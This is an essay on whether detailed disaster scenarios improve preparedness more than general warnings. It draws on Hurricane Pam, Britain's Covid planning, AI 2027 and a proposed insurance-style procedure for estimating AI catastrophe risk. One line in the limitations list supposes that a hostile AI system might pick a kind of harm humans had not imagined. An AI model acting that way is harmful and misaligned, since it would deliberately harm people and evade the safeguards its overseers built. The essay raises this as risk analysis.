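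Other parts of the work never happened. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reports the account of Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the committee. State officials had wanted to simulate an evacuation from a storm that broke through the levees, but after FEMA cut the funding, they simulated a less severe storm and did not plan the evacuation. The organisers postponed a follow-up session until July 2005, a month before Katrina, and Collins said the project produced no further planning documents in time. Michael Brown, the head of FEMA, told reporters he was "almost sure" the report on Pam had not gone to the White House.

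The Senate committee concluded in its *Hurricane Katrina* report that Pam and other exercises had put officials at every level on notice. It also thought Louisiana should have considered making up the missing federal money. These criticisms are hard to answer because the exercise had identified the danger and the remaining work was fairly clear.

The White House had meanwhile received general warnings. After the 2004 tsunami in South-East Asia, Brown told President George W. Bush that FEMA lacked the resources for a catastrophe on that scale. According to the committee's *Hurricane Katrina* report, he also repeatedly asked senior White House officials for more resources. By his account, FEMA still didn't get the money and staff it needed.

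The scenario produced at least a partial plan, while the general warnings apparently produced very little, but this is only weak evidence in favour of specific scenarios. The scenario went mainly to emergency planners, who could write plans without much money, while Brown's warnings went to people who controlled budgets and faced many other demands. Brown also had an obvious reason, after Katrina, to stress how often he had asked for help. The danger was also familiar. The opening statement in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 109-403*, which examined the exercise, described the hurricane as "predicted, known, and trackable". If a detailed scenario had such limited effects on preparations for a familiar danger, a scenario about an unfamiliar danger would probably have even less effect.

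### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

A scenario can have a large effect on planning and still leave a country badly prepared. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the public inquiry into Britain's handling of Covid-19, found that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Its official risk assessments grouped similar dangers together and described each group with a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible example for planners to work from. For infectious disease there were just two:

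| Year of assessment | Deaths in an influenza pandemic | Deaths from another emerging disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Covid-19 fell between the two scenarios. By June 2023 it had contributed to more than 225,000 deaths in Britain, even with lockdowns and vaccines. The smaller scenario was based on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, another coronavirus, which infected about 8,000 people worldwide. Planners therefore had no scenario in which a disease other than influenza caused a pandemic.

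Each scenario also included assumptions about how people would respond. In the influenza scenario, half the population fell ill and nothing slowed the spread. In the other, basic contact tracing controlled the outbreak, so a small system was enough. Neither scenario gave officials a reason to build a system that could trace the contacts of hundreds of thousands of people.

The assumptions about influenza also shaped the government's only pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011. It assumed that half the population would have symptoms and that 2.5% of those people would die without effective treatment. With a population of 67 million, that comes to

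67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths.

The strategy was largely about coping with deaths on this scale, and Hallett found that it included too little on preventing them. Matt Hancock, health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the inquiry that this was a much bigger error than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus. If he is right, adding a coronavirus to the list would have helped little unless planners also had a scenario in which people tried to stop the disease.

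In 2010 Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to swine flu, had warned officials that people might treat a reasonable worst-case scenario as a prediction. But Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency-planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, said the secretariat lacked the capacity to plan for multiple pandemic scenarios. Influenza was also a reasonable priority, and Hallett accepted that it remains the greatest pandemic risk. She criticised planners for effectively excluding everything else, although experts already knew that coronaviruses could be dangerous.

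### What the British exercises changed

Britain also ran exercises that resembled Covid-19 much more closely. In February 2016, participants in Exercise Alice worked through an imagined outbreak of MERS, a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus. The outbreak began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined some 17,000 people during a real outbreak the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, which included planning to expand testing, writing a briefing on South Korea, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation.

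The health department never assigned these actions to anyone. Its most senior civil servant later said that staff had partly carried out some of them, but they completed neither the briefing nor the planning for quarantine. The specific scenario led to specific recommendations, but they had little effect.

That October, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated the seventh week of an influenza pandemic. It showed that Britain's plans were inadequate for a severe pandemic. In February 2017 a committee of ministers asked for planning based on pandemics with different characteristics, and for work on more radical ways to control transmission. Officials set up a board to follow up the exercise, but left both requests out of its work plan. The board held no meetings between November 2018 and November 2019.

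Cygnus did change one important decision. During the exercise, officials asked Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, to approve emptying every intensive-care bed in the country, arguing that this would save more lives overall. He refused, and officials wrote new procedures for such decisions. He probably wouldn't have faced that question if he had only been given a general warning that hospitals would be under strain. The change may have been easier because it didn't require building new laboratories.

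South Korea and Taiwan were much better prepared to test and trace at scale. After the MERS outbreak in 2015, South Korea expanded its capacity to isolate patients and built a network of public and private laboratories that could rapidly increase testing. Taiwan had learned similar lessons from SARS, while Britain had only one confirmed case of that disease. This fits the pattern at Midway, where a real disaster made people act on information they might otherwise have set aside.

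It is hard to say how much of Britain's failure came from the influenza scenario. Hallett also blamed a confusing system of responsibilities, shortages of staff and money, and advisers who were reluctant to challenge a consensus. She agreed with some of the expert witnesses that nobody could reasonably expect a country to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale. But the scenario did affect what officials bought, practised and asked their advisers about. One vivid scenario can narrow preparation in this way even when the danger it describes is real.

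### Recommendations and the government's response

Hallett recommended a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk, with more attention to prevention and to emergencies that make one another worse. She also wanted a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, and "red teams" of outside experts to challenge the assumptions before such exercises and in government planning generally.

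Planning for more scenarios is in some tension with the advice of several witnesses. Patrick Vallance, formerly the government's chief scientific adviser, said it was impossible to have a specific response ready for every eventuality, and emphasised capabilities that are useful in many of them. But planners can use scenarios to choose those capabilities. Suppose a team considers four routes of infection, three levels of lethality, and diseases that do or don't spread before symptoms appear, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 outlines. The team can ask which outlines would require mass testing, isolation or protective equipment, and prioritise whatever many of them have in common, without writing 24 plans.

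The UK government had already added more general pandemic scenarios to its 2022 risk assessment. In its January 2025 response to Hallett, it said it had strengthened the national risk assessment, brought in more external challenge and designed a national programme of exercises. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* noted two gaps. The government promised to strengthen its own red teams but did not mention bringing in outsiders, and it planned a national pandemic exercise for autumn 2025 without committing to one every three years.

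A later UK government update lists a revised public risk register and other new publications on resilience. In November 2025 the inquiry published its second report, and an excerpt in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) lists planning for multiple scenarios first among the lessons for future emergencies. The government has since responded to that report too. These changes make it less likely that one scenario will dominate again. However, Britain had plenty of documents before 2020, and a longer list of scenarios will help only if ministers pay for what it shows is missing.

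### Checking a scenario as events unfold

Officials may take a scenario more seriously if its early steps come true. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed story about rapid progress in artificial intelligence, with dates that readers can check against events. In February 2026 two of its authors, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In July they revised this to "more like 75%". If that pace continued, a development that the scenario placed 24 months after publication would take about 32 months.

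A general warning that artificial intelligence will become dangerous does not predict a pace that readers can check against events. A specific scenario can, but the people who wrote the scenario graded it themselves, and had to decide which events counted and how to combine them. An independent group could apply the same method with rules fixed in advance. Even then, a good score on the early steps would not show that the ending was likely, or that the scenario had led anyone to make a better decision.

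### Comparing scenarios and warnings fairly

People remember Hurricane Pam and Exercise Alice because similar disasters followed. To avoid this bias, researchers could list every emergency exercise and official general warning from a given decade, whether or not a disaster came afterwards, and check how budgets, laws and staffing had changed five years later. If exercises led to more action than warnings about equally serious dangers, that would be better evidence than any single case. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because governments may hold exercises mainly on subjects they already intend to act on.

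An experiment could deal with that problem. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, many of which have their own emergency planners. Researchers could recruit 400 and randomly divide them into four equal groups:

- One group receives a general warning about disasters that could overwhelm the county.
- Another receives one detailed scenario.
- A third receives several shorter scenarios with different causes.
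- The last receives nothing new until the study is over.

The three sets of material should be equally long and come from the same officials, and every county should be able to apply for the same grant. A year later, the researchers would count the counties that had paid for a new precaution, because planners' stated intentions are a poor substitute for that count. Suppose 30 of the 100 counties in the warning group had done so, compared with 45 of the 100 that received one detailed scenario. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 3% of the time.

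The researchers should then run a surprise exercise in every county, based on a disaster that none of the material had described. This would show whether a detailed scenario had improved preparation in general or only for the disaster it described. If the counties with one scenario spent the most money but did worst in the surprise exercise, they would have repeated Britain's mistake. If those with several scenarios did better than the warning group on both measures, sceptics would have to accept that specific scenarios can improve decisions. If the warning group did just as well, writing out the details would be hard to justify on these grounds.

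## How generated scenarios and mechanism-based models can be combined

Detailed scenarios can reveal overlooked dangers, but they can also make those dangers seem more likely than they are. One response is for one group to write scenarios that extend the list of ways civilisation could fail, and for modellers to test them. The modellers check whether each failure could happen, then estimate its probability and the harm it would do. Both groups also need to keep an estimate of the residual risk, because there will still be failures nobody has imagined.

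### One scenario from story to estimate

The invented country that gets its drinking water from deep wells is a convenient test because nobody could misuse the result. In that scenario, hardly any pumps broke for thirty years, the experienced technicians retired, and then all the towns lost their water at about the same time.

Engineers would first check each link against what they know about machines. Suppose, with invented figures, that the country has 10,000 towns with one pump each, all installed in the same year. The pumps last 35 years on average, and the technicians can rebuild 300 a year.

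The most important step in the story is unrealistic, because pumps don't usually wear out together. If their lifetimes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years, about 1,600 pumps fail in the first thirty years, so the technicians get plenty of practice. Failures outnumber repairs from the 29th year to the 41st, and by the end about 4,200 towns have no working pump. That would be a serious crisis, but it would build up over thirteen years, giving the government time to train more technicians.

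The writer can now drop the scenario or look for something that would make the pumps fail closer together, such as a rubber seal that every pump shares and that hardens at the same age. If the standard deviation is one year instead of five, almost no pumps fail in the first thirty years, but 38% fail in the 35th year. By the end of the 37th year, about 8,400 towns have no working pump. This version fits the original story, and engineers can test it. They can check purchase records to see how many pumps share a seal, and heat samples of the rubber in an oven to learn in months how it ages over decades.

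To estimate the probability, the engineers might give 0.2 to the chance that nearly all the pumps use the same type of seal. If they do, the chance that the seals harden at nearly the same age might be 0.1, and the chance that nobody notices in time might be 0.5. The product is 0.01. The water company could reduce the chance that nobody notices by opening twenty pumps after twenty years and measuring the rubber, which would cost very little.

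However, this scenario would not end civilisation. The wells are still full, so people could draw water by hand, and other countries could send pumps and tankers. The scenario could threaten civilisation only if the shared part were in equipment that most of the world depends on and cannot replace. The writer could look for such equipment in another round.

Most scenarios should probably end this way, discarded or scaled down. The work would still have improved the water company's risk model, which might have treated pump failures as independent and left out the seal.

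### Running the model under many assumptions

The result depends heavily on figures that nobody knows well, such as how much the lifetimes vary. Steven Bankes, then at RAND, addressed this kind of problem in his 1993 article *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*. He proposed that when a model is not accurate enough to predict what will happen, analysts can run it many times under different assumptions and see how the results change. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes used this idea to look for long-term policies that would work reasonably well across many possible futures, even if they were not the best for any one of them.

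The pump model is simple enough to show the method. The table gives the largest share of towns without a working pump at any one time:

| Standard deviation of pump lifetimes | 300 repairs a year | 600 repairs a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| 5 years | 42% | 10% |
| 1 year | 84% | 69% |

Doubling the number of repairs almost solves the problem if the lifetimes vary widely, but it helps much less if the pumps share a weak seal. A planner who didn't know which row was right could instead have the technicians rebuild 300 pumps every year from the start, beginning with any that have failed. They would get through all 10,000 in 34 years, before most of the pumps would have failed, and no backlog would develop in any row. They would also stay in practice. The policy costs more in the early years, but the planner can defend it without knowing how the rubber ages.

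Lempert and others later used computer searches to find the combinations of assumptions under which a policy fails, and treated each combination as a scenario. A writer can then start from the worst cell in the table and work out how a country might get there, and a modeller can read a story and notice a cause that the model lacks.

The searches can only cover what somebody has put in the model. Nanayakkara, Diakopoulos and Hullman (2020), in *Anticipatory Ethics and the Role of Uncertainty*, describe scenario writing as a kind of modelling, in which people choose which features of society to include and estimate how each one behaves. More research can improve the estimates, but if a team studying faked election videos leaves out social media, none of its scenarios will show a video spreading there. Similarly, a million runs of the pump model would never show that the wells could become polluted.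 Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest consulting people from other fields to find missing features. They also doubt that the inventors of a technology are the best people to judge its effects, because inventors have reasons to expect good ones.

### From an insurance questionnaire to a permanent procedure

Insurers already estimate the cost of disasters that have never happened. The Atlanta car bomb scenario comes from a questionnaire that the US government's terrorism-insurance programme sends to insurers. It specifies the street corner, the time of day, the wind and the area the radioactive material would reach. Each company has to estimate its losses from damaged property, interrupted business and claims by injured workers. The passage contains no question about how likely the attack is.

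Carpenter and colleagues want to build a permanent procedure on this model for catastrophes caused by advanced AI, and to add probabilities. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit organisation or part of a government, writes the narratives. A separate community of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, estimates the probabilities and losses. Each round has five steps:

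1. The agency writes a detailed narrative of one catastrophe.
2. The underwriters estimate how often such a catastrophe would happen and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, they use any real disasters to update their estimates for kinds of event that have already happened.
4. The agency combines the estimates into a new total.
5. It publishes the narrative and the revised estimates, then begins another narrative.

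Carpenter and colleagues call this total the "process-knowable risk estimate" because it covers only catastrophes that people have observed or imagined.

A narrative in their sense describes a series of events, the people, machines or natural forces that cause each one, and the circumstances. This gives underwriters much more detail than the one-line questions common in prediction markets. The most useful narratives also include at least one point where a different action would have prevented the disaster, such as the inspection after twenty years in the pump scenario.

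Separating the two groups is meant to keep frightening stories from turning directly into high estimates. A narrator can describe the end of the world, and the underwriters can still decide that its probability is close to zero. If the underwriters are as frightened as the narrator, the procedure can do harm, particularly in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to average with. Suppose a realistic estimate is $5 billion a year and frightened underwriters give $50 billion in one round. Averaging that figure with one realistic estimate gives $27.5 billion, while averaging it with nine gives $9.5 billion.

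Separation may not be enough, for two reasons. The underwriters read the same vivid narrative, so it may inflate their estimates too. The paper's argument for separation also assumes that underwriters estimate frequency more accurately for larger calamities. The opposite seems more likely, since insurers have the most experience with small, frequent losses. The agency could check for both problems by asking a second group of underwriters to estimate the probability of the same outcome without reading the story.

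### The loss model and the bias formula

The model treats catastrophes as sudden losses that arrive at random. Each kind has a yearly rate, λ, and a mean loss, ξ, so the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. Suppose that one imagined catastrophe would happen on average once in a thousand years and cost $5,000 billion. Its expected loss is

0.001 × $5,000 billion = $5 billion a year.

An insurer that set aside this amount each year would need a thousand years to save enough for one such event. Carpenter and colleagues therefore also calculate the variance, which measures how widely losses vary around the average.

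They compare their procedure with an analyst who studies only past events but may still notice some of the imagined risks. Let π be the chance that this analyst notices a particular one. On average the analyst counts only π × λ × ξ for that risk, while the speculators count all of λ × ξ. The difference, added up over all the imagined risks, is

bias = Σ (π − 1)λξ.

If π is 0.1 in the example, this gives

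(0.1 − 1) × 0.001 × $5,000 billion = −$4.5 billion a year.

The minus sign means that the analyst's estimate is too low. A more familiar risk, with a yearly rate of 0.02, a mean loss of $100 billion and a 0.6 chance that the analyst notices it, contributes another −$0.8 billion, for a total of −$5.3 billion. Most of the bias comes from the large risk that the analyst would probably overlook.

Carpenter and colleagues also consider an analyst who gets better at noticing risks over time. In that case, the advantage of organised speculation is greatest in the early rounds.

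### What happens if the underwriters are wrong

The formula compares the analyst's estimate with the speculators' estimate, not with the truth. Suppose the underwriters overstate the rate of the first catastrophe tenfold and put it at once in a hundred years. They then expect a loss of $50 billion a year when the true figure is $5 billion, an overestimate of $45 billion. Putting their rate into the formula gives a bias of −$45 billion for the analyst who did not speculate. The underwriters' error therefore makes the argument for speculation look stronger.

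On these figures, underwriters who overstate the rate by a factor of more than 1.9 are further from the truth than the analyst who usually misses the risk. That margin is small, given that naming a possible cause more than tripled one estimate in Tversky and Kahneman's forecasting experiment. An underestimate can be wrong by at most $5 billion a year here, while an overestimate can be wrong by any amount. However, missing a real catastrophe may do more damage than paying for an unnecessary precaution, so the smaller error in dollars is not always the better one.

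The paper allows for mistakes in the underwriters' estimates of losses, but it assumes they average out to zero. Such mistakes make the total less certain without making it too high or too low. If detailed stories consistently push estimates upwards, more rounds will not remove the error. So the paper's claim that even biased speculation is better than none, as long as it produces new scenarios, holds only if the resulting estimates are reasonably good.

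The model also separates gradual losses from sudden ones and deliberately ignores the gradual ones. The loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would therefore add nothing to the total until it caused a sudden disaster. The model also requires losses to have a finite average. This suits an insurer but not human extinction, because people disagree about whether any sum of money could represent extinction, and no insurer would survive to pay it.

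Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that people who have imagined many catastrophes may underestimate the ones they have missed, while a less methodical analyst might assume that the unknown risk is very large. If the agency published its estimate of the residual risk next to the total in every round, readers would at least see that the total was incomplete.

The paper lists other limitations:

- The model treats catastrophes as independent. In practice, one attack may lead to others after somebody discovers a new method, and the failure of a power grid can spread to transport and finance.
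- Narrators may prefer dramatic events, or ones that resemble disasters they already know. More varied teams and outside audits would help, but some blind spots would remain.
- Malicious people could learn from the published narratives. A hostile AI system might also choose a kind of harm that humans had not imagined. Keeping some narratives secret would reduce this danger but make it harder to share knowledge.
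- The model assumes a policymaker who cares only about average losses, although most governments would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe.
- It does not give a value to the expertise that would disappear if an established institute closed.
- It does not model the use of scenarios to find new precautions in enough detail, although this may be one of the main benefits.

Carpenter and colleagues also warn regulators against adopting the strictest rule just because an exercise ended in disaster. A fair exercise would include the best response people could make. The paper reports no trial of the full procedure and suggests that trying it is the best way to find out whether the idea has little value.

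### When to stop

Writing and assessing narratives costs money, so the agency needs a rule for when to stop. It continues as long as the next round is worth at least what it costs. A round's value consists of a more accurate estimate of losses, any new ways to reduce them, and the value of keeping future choices open.

Suppose each round costs $3 million, the first is worth $10 million, and each later round is worth 20% less than the one before. The sixth round is worth about $3.3 million and the seventh about $2.6 million, so the agency should stop after six. It can start again if circumstances change.

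In a second version of the rule, longer narratives cost more but reduce errors in the underwriters' loss estimates. The agency then has to decide how much detail to pay for as well as how many rounds to run. Extra detail improves only the precision of the estimates, and the paper does not account for the possibility that it could make a story too persuasive.

The value of a future round is the hardest figure to estimate. It depends on which catastrophe somebody will imagine next, so the agency must guess how much danger remains undiscovered before deciding whether to look for it. Carpenter and colleagues accept that this value depends on expectations that could easily change. If new kinds of risk keep appearing, the best policy may be to keep searching indefinitely.

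If, say, the last twenty narratives led to no new precautions and no important changes in the estimates, the agency would have some reason to stop, but it should first try a different group of narrators.

### Changing probabilities when somebody names a new possibility

A new scenario can also change the probabilities people assign to older ones. Suppose an engineer thinks a pump failed because of either a worn bearing (probability 0.6) or a blocked pipe (0.4). A colleague then suggests a hardened seal, which the engineer had never considered and now gives a probability of 0.1. The three probabilities must add up to one, so at least one of the old ones has to fall.

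Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that the old probabilities should fall in proportion, so that the ratio between them stays the same. The bearing was one and a half times as likely as the pipe, and it still should be:

- worn bearing: 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54
- blocked pipe: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36
- hardened seal: 0.1

The name comes from the standard Bayesian rule for learning from evidence, which works in the opposite direction. If the engineer examines the seal and rules it out, the other two probabilities rise in proportion, back to 0.6 and 0.4.

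The rule also applies when people discover a causal link that they had thought impossible. Karni and Vierø give the example of French doctors in Panama who put the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The doctors knew about the bowls and about yellow fever, but not that mosquitoes bred in the water and spread the disease. Many unanticipated failures would probably also involve an unknown connection between known things.

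Reverse Bayesianism does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get. The engineer chose 0.1, but 0.01 or 0.5 would also have satisfied the rule. Modellers still need evidence about the mechanism to choose the figure.

Philosophers have also questioned whether the old ratios should always stay the same. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, distinguish two ways of becoming aware of more possibilities. Someone who expects a cinema to show either a thriller or a comedy may realise that it could show a drama, which adds a possibility. They may also realise that the film's language could be easy or difficult, which divides the existing possibilities more finely. If they thought a German film was twice as likely as a French one, it is natural to think that neither discovery should change that ratio.

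Steele and Stefánsson accept the rule in the restricted cases its supporters studied but deny that rationality always requires it. They argue that becoming aware of new possibilities can change how people understand the old ones, so there may be no clear line between beliefs that should change and those that should not.

Suppose, for example, that in 1980 an analyst thought nuclear war and natural disease were equally likely to cause human extinction. Two years later, the analyst learned about nuclear winter, in which smoke from a nuclear war could block sunlight and ruin harvests. The rule would keep the old ratio, so the two would still count as equally likely, even though the analyst had learned of a new way for nuclear war to kill people and none for disease. A defender of the rule could reply that the old estimate for nuclear war covered only extinction from blast and radiation, and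 that extinction from smoke is a separate possibility. The rule then works, but the analyst must first decide what the old estimate meant.

Other researchers have proposed ways to deal with such cases. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) proposes two stages, in which people first revise their set of possibilities and then extend their beliefs to cover it. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) takes into account that becoming aware of something can itself be evidence. Schipper (2025) shows that a person with even slight doubts about their old probabilities may reasonably abandon them after such a discovery. For example, an official who learns that their list of risks missed a serious danger might start to distrust the whole list.

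Who suggests a new possibility also matters. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) discusses the objection that people may reveal possibilities strategically. For example, a consultant who sells emergency shelters has a reason to describe disasters that shelters would help with. An official who hears the consultant's advice should consider which disasters were left out, as well as how likely the named ones are.

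### Taking a new danger out of the residual

Existential-risk analysts often have another option, because many of them have already set aside some probability for unforeseen causes. Suppose an analyst's estimates for the next century are those in the first column below. A team then describes a new danger, and specialists give it a probability of 1%. The analyst could reduce everything else in proportion or take the 1% entirely from the residual:

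| Outcome over the century | Before | Reduce all in proportion | Take from the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| No existential catastrophe | 90% | 89.1% | 90% |
| Catastrophe from a known cause | 6% | 5.94% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from an unforeseen cause | 4% | 3.96% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from the newly named cause | – | 1% | 1% |

The total risk rises from 10% to 10.9% under the first method and stays at 10% under the second. If the residual was meant to cover every unforeseen cause, the second method is the natural starting point, because the 4% already included the new danger and identifying it does not make it more likely. Carpenter and colleagues likewise treat each newly imagined catastrophe as removed from the unimagined part of the total.

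But the discovery may also show that the 4% was wrong. The analyst might raise the residual if a small team found a serious new danger in a week, since many others may remain undiscovered, and lower it if a large team found only one in ten years. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their theory to people who expect to discover things they cannot yet describe, so it can formally represent this kind of residual. But the theory does not supply the figure, so analysts should state what they thought the residual covered before the search began. Otherwise they could raise or lower the total after every discovery to suit their preferred conclusion.

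### Which scenarios deserve study

Narrators will always produce more scenarios than specialists have time to examine. One principle for choosing among them comes from the philosopher Huw Price, who argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more damage a possible failure would do, the less likely it needs to be before people take it seriously. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that had dismissed talk of existential risk from AI, but he meant the principle to apply to any hazard.

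His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Six months before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, the company responsible for the seals on the booster rockets, had warned that the seals could fail and kill the crew. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours that it was too dangerous to launch. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, but overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about one in 100. The shuttle program eventually lost two of its 135 flights, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

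Price concludes that the burden of proof should depend on how harmful a mistake would be. Hospitals send many people with chest pain for tests they turn out not to need, because missing a heart attack is worse than an unnecessary test. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free, because convicting an innocent person is worse. When a mistake could lead to human extinction, he thinks anyone who wants to dismiss the danger needs a very strong case.

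The larger the possible loss, the less probable a scenario needs to be to justify studying it. Suppose that a study costs $1 million and, if the danger is real, will prevent 1% of the loss. For a possible loss of $5 billion, it would save $50 million, so the study is worthwhile if the probability of the danger being real is at least one in 50. For a possible loss of $5,000 billion, it would save $50 billion, so a probability of one in 50,000 is enough.

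If analysts used this calculation alone, the most extravagant stories would always rank highest, because a writer could make up for any lack of evidence by imagining a larger loss. Price also recognises that *Challenger* was an unusually clear case, because the people giving the warning had designed the part that failed. Nobody has comparable expertise in new ways for civilisation to end. The principle therefore needs a minimum standard, such as requiring that a scenario not contradict well-established science. The risk that an argument for safety is flawed, which Ord and colleagues calculated, is a reason to check carefully before dismissing a scenario, but it doesn't make every scenario credible.

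The amount of evidence required should also depend on what people propose to do. Asking a specialist to spend an hour on a scenario requires very little evidence, while banning a useful technology requires much more. A team could apply this by checking scenarios in stages. Suppose it starts with 1,000 scenarios and spends an hour on each, which is enough to reject those that break a known physical law or repeat a danger already on the list. It then spends a week on each of the best 50 and six months on each of the best five. At 40 hours a week, this would take one person about four years, compared with 500 years if all 1,000 scenarios got six months each.

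A danger that looks foolish after an hour's checking may still be real, as the case of mirror life suggests. The team could guard against this by also choosing a few rejected scenarios at random for the longer checks. If one of those turned out to be serious, the team would know that it was rejecting too many scenarios in the first hour.
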